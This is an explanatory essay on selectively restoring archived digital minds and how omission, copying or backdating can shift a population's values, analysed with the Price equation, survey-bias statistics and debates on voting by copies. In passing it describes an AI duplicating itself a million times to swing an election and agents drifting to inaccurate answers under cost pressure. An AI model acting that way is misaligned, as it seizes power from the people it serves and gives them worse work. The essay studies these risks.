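# Selective restoration of backed-up minds and its effect on a population's values

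## What is a backed-up mind, and what does restoring one involve?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether it began as a human brain or as an AI system. Selective restoration means restarting some saved digital minds and not others, for example after a disaster has wiped out most of a population. Because the minds are software, whoever holds the backups can restart the lost ones. The choice of which to restart could change what the population as a whole values, even if nobody edits any individual mind. No society of digital minds exists yet, so the scenario is hypothetical.

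Suppose a society has a million digital minds, and a backup service saves each of them once a month. An attack or a fault then stops nearly all the minds. The backups survive in a separate store, but the remaining computers can run only fifty thousand minds, so someone has to decide which ones to restore.

Each monthly save is a snapshot, the complete state of one mind at one date. The store that holds the snapshots is the archive. Restoration means starting a mind running again from a snapshot, and every running copy is an instance. One snapshot can be used to start any number of instances, and each instance can be saved in further snapshots. All the instances and snapshots that descend from one original mind form a lineage. The restorer is whoever decides what to run, whether or not they have the right to decide. This could be an elected council, the company that owns the computers, a surviving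 mind that has the passwords, or the attacker. If an automatic recovery program does the work, the restorer is whoever wrote its list of priorities.

### Emulated brains and AI systems

An emulated brain is a computer model of a brain, in this scenario the brain of a particular person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what the original does, and an emulation does so by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If the model were asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, its answer would probably be made up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none. An archive of diary-trained models would therefore preserve people's opinions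 as they once wrote them down, but little of what would have led them to form new ones.

AI systems need not resemble any brain. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) count both emulations and AI systems as digital minds. They hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious and that some AIs with quite different designs could be. They find it unclear whether present or near-term AIs are conscious. Whether archived minds are conscious affects what a restorer owes them, but a shift in a population's values requires only minds that have aims and act on them.

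People can already save and copy AI systems exactly. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that runs them. Copying these files copies the model, and a single copy can serve many separate conversations at once. The files don't include what an instance has picked up since training, such as the conversation in progress, its notes or a half-finished task. A complete snapshot of a working AI agent has to include this data too, which is just as easy to copy. It is less clear how far current systems have settled values of their own.

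### The state of brain emulation and preservation

Nobody has emulated a human brain. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the largest complete brain map by number of neurons. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with just over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses by late 2025 was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and proofreaders had finished only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Images of an entire human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), though recent compression methods can shrink such data up to 128-fold.

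A wiring map shows which neurons connect but little about how each one behaves. Researchers cannot yet infer the behaviour from the wiring, and no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Without this knowledge, modellers have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Dueweke (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that needed Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

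A virtual fly drew much more public attention in March 2026. It walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats, partly controlled by a model of about 140,000 neurons wired like those of a real fly. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026) states that the walking comes from separate controllers trained to imitate real flies, and that learning, plasticity and changing internal states are largely absent. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports on neuroscientists who wanted evidence beyond a video, such as known markers of working memory. The inability to learn matters most for the restoration scenario, because experience does not change a mind that cannot learn, so a snapshot from one year would be much like a snapshot from another.

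Brain preservation aims to create an archive of physical brains. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals and keep it cold, in the hope that some later technology can scan or revive it. In *Less Dead*, the company Nectome announced a method for people at the end of life. It claims that the method preserves every synapse and that the preserved brain stays stable for hundreds of years in the cold. Nectome is describing its own product, but there is some evidence for the claim about structure. Future Timeline (2026) describes pig brains in which electron microscopy showed membranes intact and synapses defined clearly enough for researchers to trace the wiring. The researchers did not recover any brain activity, consciousness or memory.

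*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* acknowledges that it is still unknown whether structure alone is enough to keep a memory, let alone a person. It cites an experiment in which nematode worms learned a behaviour and still showed it after being frozen and revived. A nematode has about 300 neurons, and no independent group has repeated the result.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether a well-preserved brain contains enough information to build a working emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them in the second half of 2024, and the median respondent put the chance at about 40%. On the related question of whether at least some long-term memories could be decoded from such a brain, answers clustered around 75% and around 10%, with a median of 41%, so the 40% figure should not be read as a consensus. Only 7% to 12% of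 invited scientists responded, and those interested in the idea may have been more likely to do so.

The same respondents put the first human emulation at around 2125. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, predicts one within a few decades, and emulations of a fly or a larval zebrafish in three to eight years. Part of the gap may reflect who was answering, since the article draws on people who work on emulation. Both dates for a human emulation are based on expert judgment rather than a measured trend.

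### Starting a mind again

To restore a mind, the restorer picks a snapshot, checks that the file is complete and free of tampering, finds hardware that can run it and loads the saved state. The mind then needs a way to perceive and act. For an AI agent, this might be a text channel and a set of software tools. An emulated brain needs a real or virtual body that supplies sights, sounds and the chemical signals a brain normally receives, and that turns the brain's activity into speech or movement.

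Once running, the instance carries on from the saved moment, with the memories, loyalties and opinions the mind had then and no knowledge of what came later. Philosophers disagree about whether it is the same person as the mind that was lost. Bostrom and Shulman liken a human's survival as an emulation to waking from a coma. Either way, the instance holds the values in the snapshot, which is what matters for the population's values. Two instances from one snapshot start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ.

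Restoration also has uses outside catastrophes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping copies of early AIs so that a later, safer society can compensate them for the restrictions it once placed on them. They also suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto changes to its later self. Both uses require someone to maintain an archive long before any catastrophe and to decide what goes into it.

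### What a population values

A population's values are the distribution of aims and moral views among the minds that are running. Archived minds also have views, but they cannot vote, argue or spend while stored. There are several ways to summarize the distribution, and they can give conflicting results.

Suppose ten minds each rate, from 0 to 10, how far their society should put growth ahead of caution. Six answer 4 and four answer 9. The average is 6, which favors growth, but caution would win a vote by six to four. If two of the minds that answered 9 control the electricity supply, the society may pursue growth regardless of the vote. A restoration could change one of these measures without changing the others, so anyone who says that a restoration changed a population's values needs to specify which measure they mean.

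### Losing the minds and keeping the machines

In a human society, an event that kills most of the population usually ruins the economy as well. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could hack or replace a population of digital minds, leave the hardware intact, and take over its production. The machines can go back to work as soon as other minds occupy them, and suitable minds are easy to copy. The attacker therefore has more to gain than an invader who massacres a human population, and so has more reason to attack.

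The same work explains how the loss could be so complete. Copies of one mind share its weaknesses, so an attacker who obtains a single copy can experiment on it in private until an attack succeeds, then use that attack on every other copy. Easy distribution and dependence on common infrastructure also favour attacks on many targets at once, and Bostrom and Shulman think that rare, very large events could account for much of the expected damage. These arguments rest on the properties of software, because there has been no case to observe. Defenders would also have copies to experiment on.

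Bostrom and Shulman consider an attacker who brings in other minds. An attacker who also seized the archive could do something less conspicuous and restore only the residents who are likely to cooperate. Every mind in the new population would be a former member of the old one, with its memories intact, so an outside observer who checked identities one by one would find nothing wrong.

A catastrophe is not strictly necessary either. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay about minds much like ours that run on computers, Karnofsky imagines a ruler who programs a whole community to return to an earlier state whenever the ruling power or dominant religion is about to change. The restoration problem combines the emptied machines from Bostrom and Shulman's discussion of security with the return to a saved state from Karnofsky's discussion of political stability.

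### Why somebody has to choose

Karnofsky observes that digital people could be free of every material need except the computing resources to run. At present, an emulated human would need a lot of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simplified models need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each mouse neuron. If human neurons need no more than this, a brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. That would fill about 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each, the most available on a single chip at the time of the estimate. The Allen Institute likewise speaks of an entire data center for one brain.

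A society with a million emulations would need to have found far cheaper methods, so these figures are a poor guide to its costs. Hardware could still be scarce, because copying a mind is fast and, without limits on reproduction, a digital population would tend to grow until it filled its machines. Any loss of hardware would then leave more minds than places. The archive adds to the mismatch because it holds a snapshot of each mind from every date the backup service saved it. In the example above, ten years of monthly saves would produce 120 million snapshots for fifty thousand places.

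Running everyone more slowly would probably do little to fit more minds on the same hardware, because a slow mind uses less processing power but as much memory as a fast one. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the connections between chips limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw speed does. The restorer could instead have the minds take turns, loading each one for a while and then saving it again. If a million minds shared fifty thousand places, each would be awake for one day in twenty. This is a real alternative to leaving most of them in storage, but somebody would still have to decide the order, and work that needs continuous attention would suffer.

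Who remains in an archive can depend on money and on the persistence of relatives, even when nobody sets out to select anyone. Early cryonics is only an analogy, because nobody has revived any of the people it preserved, but it shows how this can happen. In 1967 the Cryonics Society of California carried out the first preservation of a human being, the psychology professor James Bedford. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* recounts that the early cryonics organizations depended on relatives to keep paying for refrigeration, and that families generally stopped after a year or two. The society folded and its clients thawed, except for Bedford, who remains preserved.

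A restorer with limited capacity has three things to decide: which lineages to run, how many instances of each, and from which snapshot. Even a tiny archive leaves enormous room. Take ten lineages with five snapshots apiece and computers that can run four instances. There are fifty snapshots to draw on, and the restorer may use any of them more than once, so the number of different populations is the number of ways to pick four items from fifty with repetition allowed:

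(53 × 52 × 51 × 50) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 292,825.

One of those populations consists of four copies of one mind from the same day. Others contain four different people, or one person at four different ages.

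## How can a population's values change when no mind is altered?

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 minds, of which 600 favour policy A and 400 favour a rival policy B. If the restorer runs one instance of each mind from its latest snapshot, A keeps its majority. A restorer who wants B to win can give B the majority without editing any mind.

One method is omission. The restorer leaves 201 of the A minds in storage, and B leads by 400 to 399. Another is copying. The restorer runs every mind and adds 201 extra copies of B minds, and B leads by 601 to 600 if each copy counts as a full member. A third method, backdating, is possible if some A minds used to favour B. The restorer runs every mind once but starts 101 of the A minds from snapshots taken when they still favoured B, and B leads by 501 to 499.

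Backdating needs about half as many interventions as omission or copying because each backdated A mind takes one supporter from A and gives one to B, which shortens A's lead of 200 by two. Leaving out an A mind, or adding a copy of a B mind, shortens the lead by one, so the restorer has to do it 201 times. The restorer could get the same result as backdating by replacing 101 A minds with second copies of B minds. That needs no extra hardware either, but each replacement takes both an omission and a copy.

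### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published an equation that separates these effects. Biologists use it to describe how the average of a trait changes between parents and offspring. Applied to a restoration, it is:

change in mean = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

- z is a mind's value score in its latest snapshot. In the example, a mind that favours B scores 1 and a mind that favours A scores 0, so the mean score, z̄, is the share that favours B, or 0.4.
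- w is the number of running instances of that mind: 0 if the restorer omits it, 1 if the restorer runs it once, 2 if it has one extra copy.
- w̄ is the average of w over the archive, which equals the number of running instances divided by the number of archived minds.
- Δz is the score a mind's instances start with, minus z. It is zero unless the restorer uses an older snapshot in which the mind held a different view.
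- E means the average over all archived minds.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which equals E(wz) − w̄z̄. It is positive when minds with higher scores tend to get more instances.

The first term, the selection effect, is the part of the change that comes from which minds are running and in what numbers. The second, the within-lineage effect, is the part that comes from changes in each lineage's values.

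The equation follows from the definition of an average. The new mean is the sum of the scores of all running instances divided by their number, or E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old mean z̄ and regrouping gives the two terms. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, measures w relative to its average, so w̄ equals 1 and disappears. When w is a plain count of instances, w̄ has to stay in the equation, as it does in *On the use and abuse of Price equation concepts in ecology* (2018).

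Under omission, 799 instances are running, so w̄ is 0.799. All 400 B minds run once and score 1, so E(wz) is 0.4. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.799 × 0.4 = 0.0804, and dividing it by 0.799 gives a selection effect of 0.1006. Adding this to the original 0.4 gives 0.5006, which matches 400 out of 799. The results for the other methods are as follows.

| Restoration | A to B | w̄ | Selection effect | Within-lineage effect | Share favouring B |
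|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every mind once, latest snapshot | 600 to 400 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 40.00% |
| Omit 201 A minds | 399 to 400 | 0.799 | 0.1006 | 0 | 50.06% |
| Add 201 copies of B minds | 600 to 601 | 1.201 | 0.1004 | 0 | 50.04% |
| Backdate 101 A minds | 499 to 501 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.1010 | 50.10% |

A restorer who combines backdating with copying needs to act on even fewer minds. Starting 67 A minds from old snapshots and running two instances of each gives B a lead of 534 to 533. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that, in biology, a parent's change counts in proportion to its number of offspring. Likewise, a change in a lineage with two instances counts twice.

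In this combined case, the within-lineage effect is 0.126 and the selection effect is −0.025. The selection effect is negative because the minds with extra copies are ones that the archive lists as favouring A. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) discusses another way of dividing the total, in which the within-lineage effect is the average of Δz without weighting by w. With that division, the same restoration has a selection effect of 0.033 and a within-lineage effect of 0.067. Both pairs add up to the same change of 0.100, within rounding, so anyone who attributes part of a shift to selection has to state which division they are using.

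### Does it apply to restored minds?

The Price equation does not require reproduction, so it can apply to restoring minds even though restoring a mind is not reproduction. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) cites Price's view that selection is a separate concept from reproduction and heredity, and that it can act on collections of inanimate objects. Other researchers have since proposed similar equations for cultural change and learning, according to *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*.

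The standard equation requires every member of the new population to come from exactly one member of the old one. Restoration from an archive meets this condition because each instance starts from one snapshot of one mind. A mind made by merging two others would not meet it, nor would a mind from outside the population. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) mentions a generalized form that allows for immigration. Analyzing an attack that brings in new minds, as in the scenario Bostrom and Shulman describe, would require that form.

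Researchers also dispute whether the equation explains anything. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Gardner quotes, compare it to the football joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side, which is correct but empty. Gardner agrees that the equation predicts nothing, but defends it as a general definition of selection. It cannot forecast what a restorer will do, but someone who knows w, z and Δz for every mind can use it after a restoration to work out where a shift in values came from.

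### Small biases in a large archive

When a restorer only keeps or omits minds, the selection effect has the same form as a known error in opinion polling. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the gap between a sample's average and the population's average equals the covariance between answering the survey and the answer itself, divided by the fraction of people who answered. A restored population is in this sense a sample of the archive. Meng then rewrites the gap as a product of three factors:

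gap = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between a mind's score and whether it runs, f is the fraction of the archive that runs, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, about 0.49 in the example. The middle factor grows as f shrinks, so a weaker correlation can produce the same gap. In the omission case, with 79.9% of minds running, the correlation is 0.41. The society of a million minds from the previous section has room to run only fifty thousand. If its opinions also split 60 to 40, a correlation of about 0.05 is enough to give B the majority.

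That figure understates the bias. To get a bare majority for B, the restorer has to run 6.25% of the B minds and just under 4.17% of the A minds, so a B mind is one and a half times as likely to run as an A mind. The ratio is almost the same in the omission case, where all of the B minds and 66.5% of the A minds run. But the decisions look different from outside, because when nearly 94% of the B minds also stay in storage, no particular A mind stands out for being left there.

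Meng measured the effect in surveys before the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it was only about −0.005. Even so, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would have been no more accurate than those from a simple random sample of about 400. Nobody has measured anything similar for digital minds, but the formula is an identity, so it would hold for them too.

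The covariance can also differ from zero by chance. If the surviving hardware can run only five minds and the restorer picks them at random from the archive of 1,000, B minds will be in the majority about 32% of the time. If it can run 101, the probability is under 2%.

### What the equation leaves out

The figures so far describe the moment the minds start running. After that the minds talk to one another, and a lead of 501 to 499 could disappear within a day. If someone measures the scores again later, the equation's second term can record such changes, but the equation does not model who persuades whom.

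It also counts every archived mind equally by default. Gardner notes that some members can be given more weight, for example because they are physically larger, and the same weighting can represent unequal power. Suppose 100 of the A minds each have ten times as much influence as any other mind. The B minds then hold 400 of 1,900 units of influence, or 21%. If a restorer omits only those 100 minds, A keeps a majority of 500 to 400, but B's share of influence rises to 44%. B's share of the number of minds rises only from 40% to 44%.

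An average can hide a loss of variety as well as the likely result of a vote. Suppose 300 minds rate a policy 2 out of 10, 400 rate it 5 and 300 rate it 8, so the mean is 5. If the restorer runs only the 400 minds in the middle, the mean is still 5 and the selection effect is zero, but everyone with a strong opinion is gone. The equation will show this loss only if someone also applies it to a different score, such as each mind's distance from the mean.

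Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object to Meng's framework on similar grounds. They argue that it serves only to estimate a single figure for a population and makes no allowance for errors in the answers. Both objections also apply to an archive. A stored mind cannot answer questions, so to get the score z, an auditor would have to rely on old polls, run each mind long enough to ask it, or infer its opinions from the saved data.

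### Choosing for skills and changing values

A restorer can change the share of a population favouring B without considering policy at all. Suppose the power supply has failed and the restorer wants engineers. Of the 600 A minds, 150 are engineers, and of the 400 B minds, 200 are. The restorer runs all 350 engineers and nobody else, so B now has a majority of 200 to 150, or 57%. In the equation, w̄ is 0.35 and the covariance is 0.2 − 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.06, which gives a selection effect of 0.171. If a quarter of each group had been engineers, the result would have been 150 to 100 for A, and the share favouring B would have stayed at 40%.

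The shift depends on the link between the skill and the opinion, whatever its cause. Engineering might lead people to favour B, or a third factor, such as where they grew up, might lead them both to become engineers and to favour B.

Family size has had this kind of effect in the United States. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, analysed the answers of 12,017 adults to the General Social Survey between 2004 and 2018. People from larger families were more likely to oppose abortion and same-sex marriage. When Vogl and Freese recalculated public opinion so that each family counted once, whatever its size, opposition to abortion on request fell from 57% to 53%, and opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 41% to 38%. Differences in religiosity and education accounted for most of the link between family size and these opinions.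 The link was weaker, and sometimes reversed, for attitudes to taxes and spending, immigration and guns, so family size changed some values much more than others.

This is the closest thing to a measurement of how selection affects human values, and the effect is modest. Over the same period, opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58% to 25%, so other changes in society easily outweighed it. Vogl and Freese also caution that their calculation holds each person's views fixed, though people might have developed different views if family sizes had been different. A restorer could select much more strongly, because families differ by only a few children while a restorer can run a thousand copies of one mind and leave another in storage.

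The economist Robin Hanson expects strong selection even without a catastrophe. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy of emulated humans in which most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive people. Because certain traits are associated with productivity, he argues, the typical emulation would be married, religious, conscientious and agreeable, and would get up early. His forecast is based on what is known about human workers. If he is right about religion, selection would probably make some other opinions more common too. Among the Americans in Vogl and Freese's data, opposition to abortion and same-sex marriage was 38 to 39 percentage points higher among people who attended services weekly than among those who attended less than once a year.

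Some experimental evidence now comes from AI systems. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of twenty language-model agents that solved arithmetic problems. The agents differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a slightly changed copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced its own. A market that paid for correct answers produced agents that were right 94% of the time. Another market, which charged agents for every token (a small piece of text) they used, produced agents that wrote little and were right only 10% of the time, because shorter answers tended to be less accurate. The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have been adapting on purpose.

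Earlier arguments about selection among AIs were mostly theoretical. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reasoned that competition would favour selfish systems. The market experiment does not test that claim, because accuracy at arithmetic is an ability, not a value. It is also not a pure case of selection, because the prompts changed slightly each time they were copied. But it does show that selecting AI agents for one trait can greatly change another trait that nobody was selecting for.

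### Selecting minds and editing them

If the restorer runs all 1,000 minds from their latest snapshots but first edits 101 of the A minds to favour B, the result is 501 to 499, with a within-lineage effect of 0.101, as with backdating. The figures would also be the same if B's supporters persuaded 101 A minds after the restoration. The difference between these cases is in the minds' histories. An edited mind holds an opinion it never formed, a persuaded mind heard an argument it could have rejected, and a backdated mind holds an opinion it formed but later gave up. With omission and copying, every running mind has the view it held when the backup service last saved it.

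Selection is also more limited than editing, because it can only use what is in the archive, while an editor can produce B minds from a population that has none. Gardner shows that the covariance equals the variance of the scores multiplied by the slope of the line that best relates w to z. If all the minds agree, the variance is zero and so is the selection effect. Backdating can then change the population's values only if some of the minds once thought differently.

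Selection can change a field's standards without changing anyone's mind, as a case from medicine shows. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how American heart specialists came to rely on drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, researchers disagreed about how to test such drugs. Some wanted to count deaths, which would take years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, accepted a more regular heartbeat as evidence that a drug worked, which took days or weeks to test. Drug companies funded the second group. When one of its members, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began to test more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they continued to fund published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. A large trial reported in 1989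 that the drugs increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth's views were the same before and after the funding. Holman and Bruner conclude that to bias the consensus, "industry did not need to corrupt a single individual". To check that funding had not influenced researchers unconsciously, they built a computer model of twenty researchers who weigh evidence rationally and ignore who funds them. Funded researchers ran more trials and trained more newcomers. The simulated community became less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. When all the researchers began with the same methods, the funders had no differences to select for and the effect disappeared.

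The analogy is close, except that researchers in the model also learn from each other's results, so part of the shift comes from influence between members. In the archive example, B has its majority before any of the minds communicate.

An inspector who checked each running mind's identity would find nothing wrong, as in the attack described earlier. Long interviews about their opinions would not reveal that 201 other minds were missing either. Extra copies are easier to find, because the inspector can compare the running minds with each other. A backdated mind might mention that its memories stop some years before the disaster, but it would not know that it later came to favour A.

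To detect the shift, the inspector needs the archive or some other record of what the whole population thought. Surveys have the same problem. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, compared two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021. One reached about 25,000 Facebook users a week and overstated the share of vaccinated adults by 25 to 45 percentage points. The other reached about 2,700 randomly chosen people by telephone and was off by 5 to 20 points. The researchers could calculate these errors only because the government kept a register of vaccinations. They explain that the survey answers alone do not contain enough information to estimate the bias.

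Matching a sample to the population on a few known traits may not remove the bias. Facebook adjusted its results for age, gender and region, yet 74% of the adjusted sample had a college education, compared with 13% of Indian adults. A restorer could likewise show that the running minds match the archive in age and birthplace, even though their opinions differ from those of the archived minds.

The Facebook survey did track weekly changes closely, with a median error of 0.3 percentage points. A restored population might similarly respond to events much as the old one would have, so tracking changes in its opinions would not reveal that they differed from the old population's at the outset. A restorer who also controls the archive controls the main evidence of what was left out.

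## What happens when some minds are run as many copies?

The number of copies is the least limited of a restorer's three choices. A restorer has nobody else to omit once every opposing mind is left in storage, and backdating works only on minds that once thought differently, but copying needs only hardware. Suppose an archive holds 999 minds that favour policy A and one that favours its rival, B. To give B a majority by omission, the restorer would have to leave all 999 A minds in storage and run only the B mind. The restorer could instead run everybody and give B a majority by copying, with 1,000 instances of the B mind against 999 A minds.

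Hardware may not limit the number of copies for long. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that the number of minds can keep growing as long as their work pays for new machines. Population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. But machines are likely to be scarce right after a catastrophe, and each extra copy then takes a place from another mind. With only 1,000 places in the example, 501 copies of the B mind would win the vote, but 500 A minds would have to stay in storage.

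### Mass-produced voters

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of minds. Otherwise, anyone who can add voters without limit can win any vote. The argument depends on the copies being reliable, but they only have to keep the original's opinions until they vote.

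They also suggest that the law could treat minds of equal moral status differently. Copies that come from illegal mass replication might get less political power than similar minds with a different origin, so that nobody has a reason to make them. This rule would penalise copies for an offence they did not commit. It would also work only if the copying was illegal, and after a catastrophe the restorer may be the only authority left to make laws.

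In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a rich AI that makes a million duplicates of itself just in time to register for an election. A seven-year waiting period before they could vote, which he compares to the time immigrants typically wait to apply for citizenship, would only delay the problem by a few elections. Limiting each mind to one split a year would still let the population grow a thousandfold in a decade. The duplicates might also arrive the day before a census or apply for unemployment benefits. He thinks a society would have to either risk chaos or treat the duplicates worse than they seem to deserve.

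A seven-year waiting period for voting would be especially awkward after a restoration, when every running mind has just started. If it applied to all of them, nobody could vote for seven years and the restorer would govern unopposed. If it applied only to extra copies, someone would have to decide which of two identical instances was the extra one.

### Copying the best workers

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines an economy of emulations, or "ems", in which employers copy the workers who earn the most. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, as few as several hundred scanned people might supply all the ems, with perhaps billions or trillions of copies of each person. Hanson calls a lineage of copies from one person a clan.

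An employer who can copy the best worker for a job has little reason to hire the second best. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware once about a thousand scanned people compete for work. He expects this competition to favour people who are smart, persistent, outgoing and calm, as well as religious, conscientious early risers. They might work twelve hours a day. Reason reports that he also expects a more conformist society than today's, since most of an em's companions would be near-copies of itself or members of clans it already knew well.

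Copying lets an employer, or a restorer who wants only productive workers, be much more selective, because copies of a few minds can do work that would otherwise require many different minds. Suppose that in the archive of 600 A minds and 400 B minds, B minds are on average half a standard deviation more productive, with the same bell-shaped spread in both groups. If the restorer runs the most productive half of the archive, B's expected share rises from 40% to 49%. If the restorer instead fills the machines with copies of the ten most productive minds, the expected share rises to 72%.

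Copying also makes chance matter more. Even if productivity had nothing to do with policy, B minds would be a majority of the ten most productive minds about one time in six. Running each of those ten as a hundred copies would then make B minds a majority of a thousand instances.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), a colleague of Hanson's, agrees that employers would select but expects them to select for obedience. He argues that most people would feel little sympathy for emulations, so the law would not protect them. Whoever made the copies would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances they woke up in. Owners could run a few dozen copies of a worker under life-or-death incentives to find out what the worker could do, then demand the same from all the other copies under threat of pain. Docile workers would also be cheaper, he adds, because their owners would not have to spend money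 frightening them. In his review of the book, he asks why emulations would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they were, he thinks most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of what would happen.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that ems could be somewhat more submissive than today's workers and still be recognisably human. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week at their jobs between about 1820 and 1850, and they were still human. He also argued that threats of pain help only with routine physical labour, and that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not motivated by torture. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson noted that both men expect competition to select the most productive minds. He said the most productive people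 he knew were nothing like robots, and asked Caplan for research showing otherwise. Caplan pointed him to the economics of slavery, but Hanson wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan had cited nothing that specifically supported the claim.

Hanson also replied that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. This doesn't protect people in an archive, because the restorer already has their snapshots and needs no more volunteers. His argument from competition is also weaker here, because a restorer with no rivals can give up some output in exchange for obedience, and after a disaster may well want to. But repairing a power grid takes initiative, which Hanson thinks fear does not produce.

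Close supervision may also be harder than Caplan assumes. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey calculated that if a human owner checked on fast-running ems once a day, the ems would experience three or four years between checks.

Neither economist has data on emulations, and they disagree about what kind of character earns the most. On either view, a restorer who selects for output also selects for character and so, as with the engineers, for opinions. If Caplan is right, the new population would tend to go along with the restorer's preferred policies. Bostrom and Shulman raise a related worry that, if employers wanted compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Every copy might give informed consent, so they conclude that consent alone does not reliably protect digital minds.

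### How many votes should copies have?

The archive holds 600 A minds and 400 B minds. If the restorer adds 201 copies of B minds and each instance has one vote, B wins by 601 to 600. If the instances in each lineage share one vote, A wins by 600 to 400 however many copies the restorer makes. Lineage voting does not prevent omission or backdating, because those methods run at most one instance of each mind.

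Sharing one vote among all the copies of a mind is reasonable on the first day, when they agree about everything. Twenty years later, a hundred copies may have different jobs, families and opinions, but each will still have only a hundredth of a vote.

A compromise would let a copy's vote grow as the copy diverges. Schwitzgebel considers a similar scale for judging how bad a copy's death is. The more the lost copy differed from the one that survives, the closer its death comes to an ordinary death. In a vote, each extra copy could have a weight d, from 0 for an exact duplicate to 1 for a fully separate person. B wins once the number of extra copies multiplied by d exceeds 200, A's original lead. With 201 extra copies, d has to be above 0.995, but with 2,000 it only has to be above 0.1. If d rose steadily from 0 to 1 over ten years, 2,000 extra copies would give B the majority after one year,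 and 20,000 would after about five weeks.

Deciding what should count as divergence is also hard. If only time since the split counts, copies can earn full votes while remaining almost identical. Schwitzgebel describes two duplicates who split twenty years ago but have lived nearly the same life in parallel virtual worlds. If differences of opinion count, a copy has to disagree with its original to gain a vote, and officials have to examine its opinions.

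*How to Count AIs* (2026) is about legal liability, but its approach could be adapted to voting. It gives the example of an AI system that starts seventeen instances of itself and delegates work to other systems. It argues that to hold AI agents themselves responsible, the law must tie their actions to lasting identifiers that match coherent sets of goals. An electoral roll based on this principle would list identical copies as one voter and separate them if their goals diverged. However, it could also merge the votes of unrelated minds with the same goals, which nobody would want.

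Hanson thinks one vote per emulated mind would work badly. He considers it feasible to weight votes by a mind's speed, though this would require intrusive monitoring. He also expects the hardware cost of a mind to be roughly proportional to its speed. Ten copies at normal speed would then cost about the same as one mind at ten times that speed and have the same number of votes, so copying a mind would bring no advantage over speeding it up. But votes would in effect go to whoever controlled the hardware, and after a catastrophe that is the restorer.

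### Influence outside elections

Suppose each lineage has one vote, and the restorer runs one instance of every A mind and a hundred of every B mind. A still wins every election by 600 to 400, but 40,000 of the 40,600 running instances, or 98.5%, favour B. An A mind will rarely meet anyone else who favours A. If the instances divide the work evenly, the B minds do nearly all of it, and a strike by them would stop the economy. The A minds could pass a law that the B minds opposed, but most of the police enforcing it would probably be B minds.

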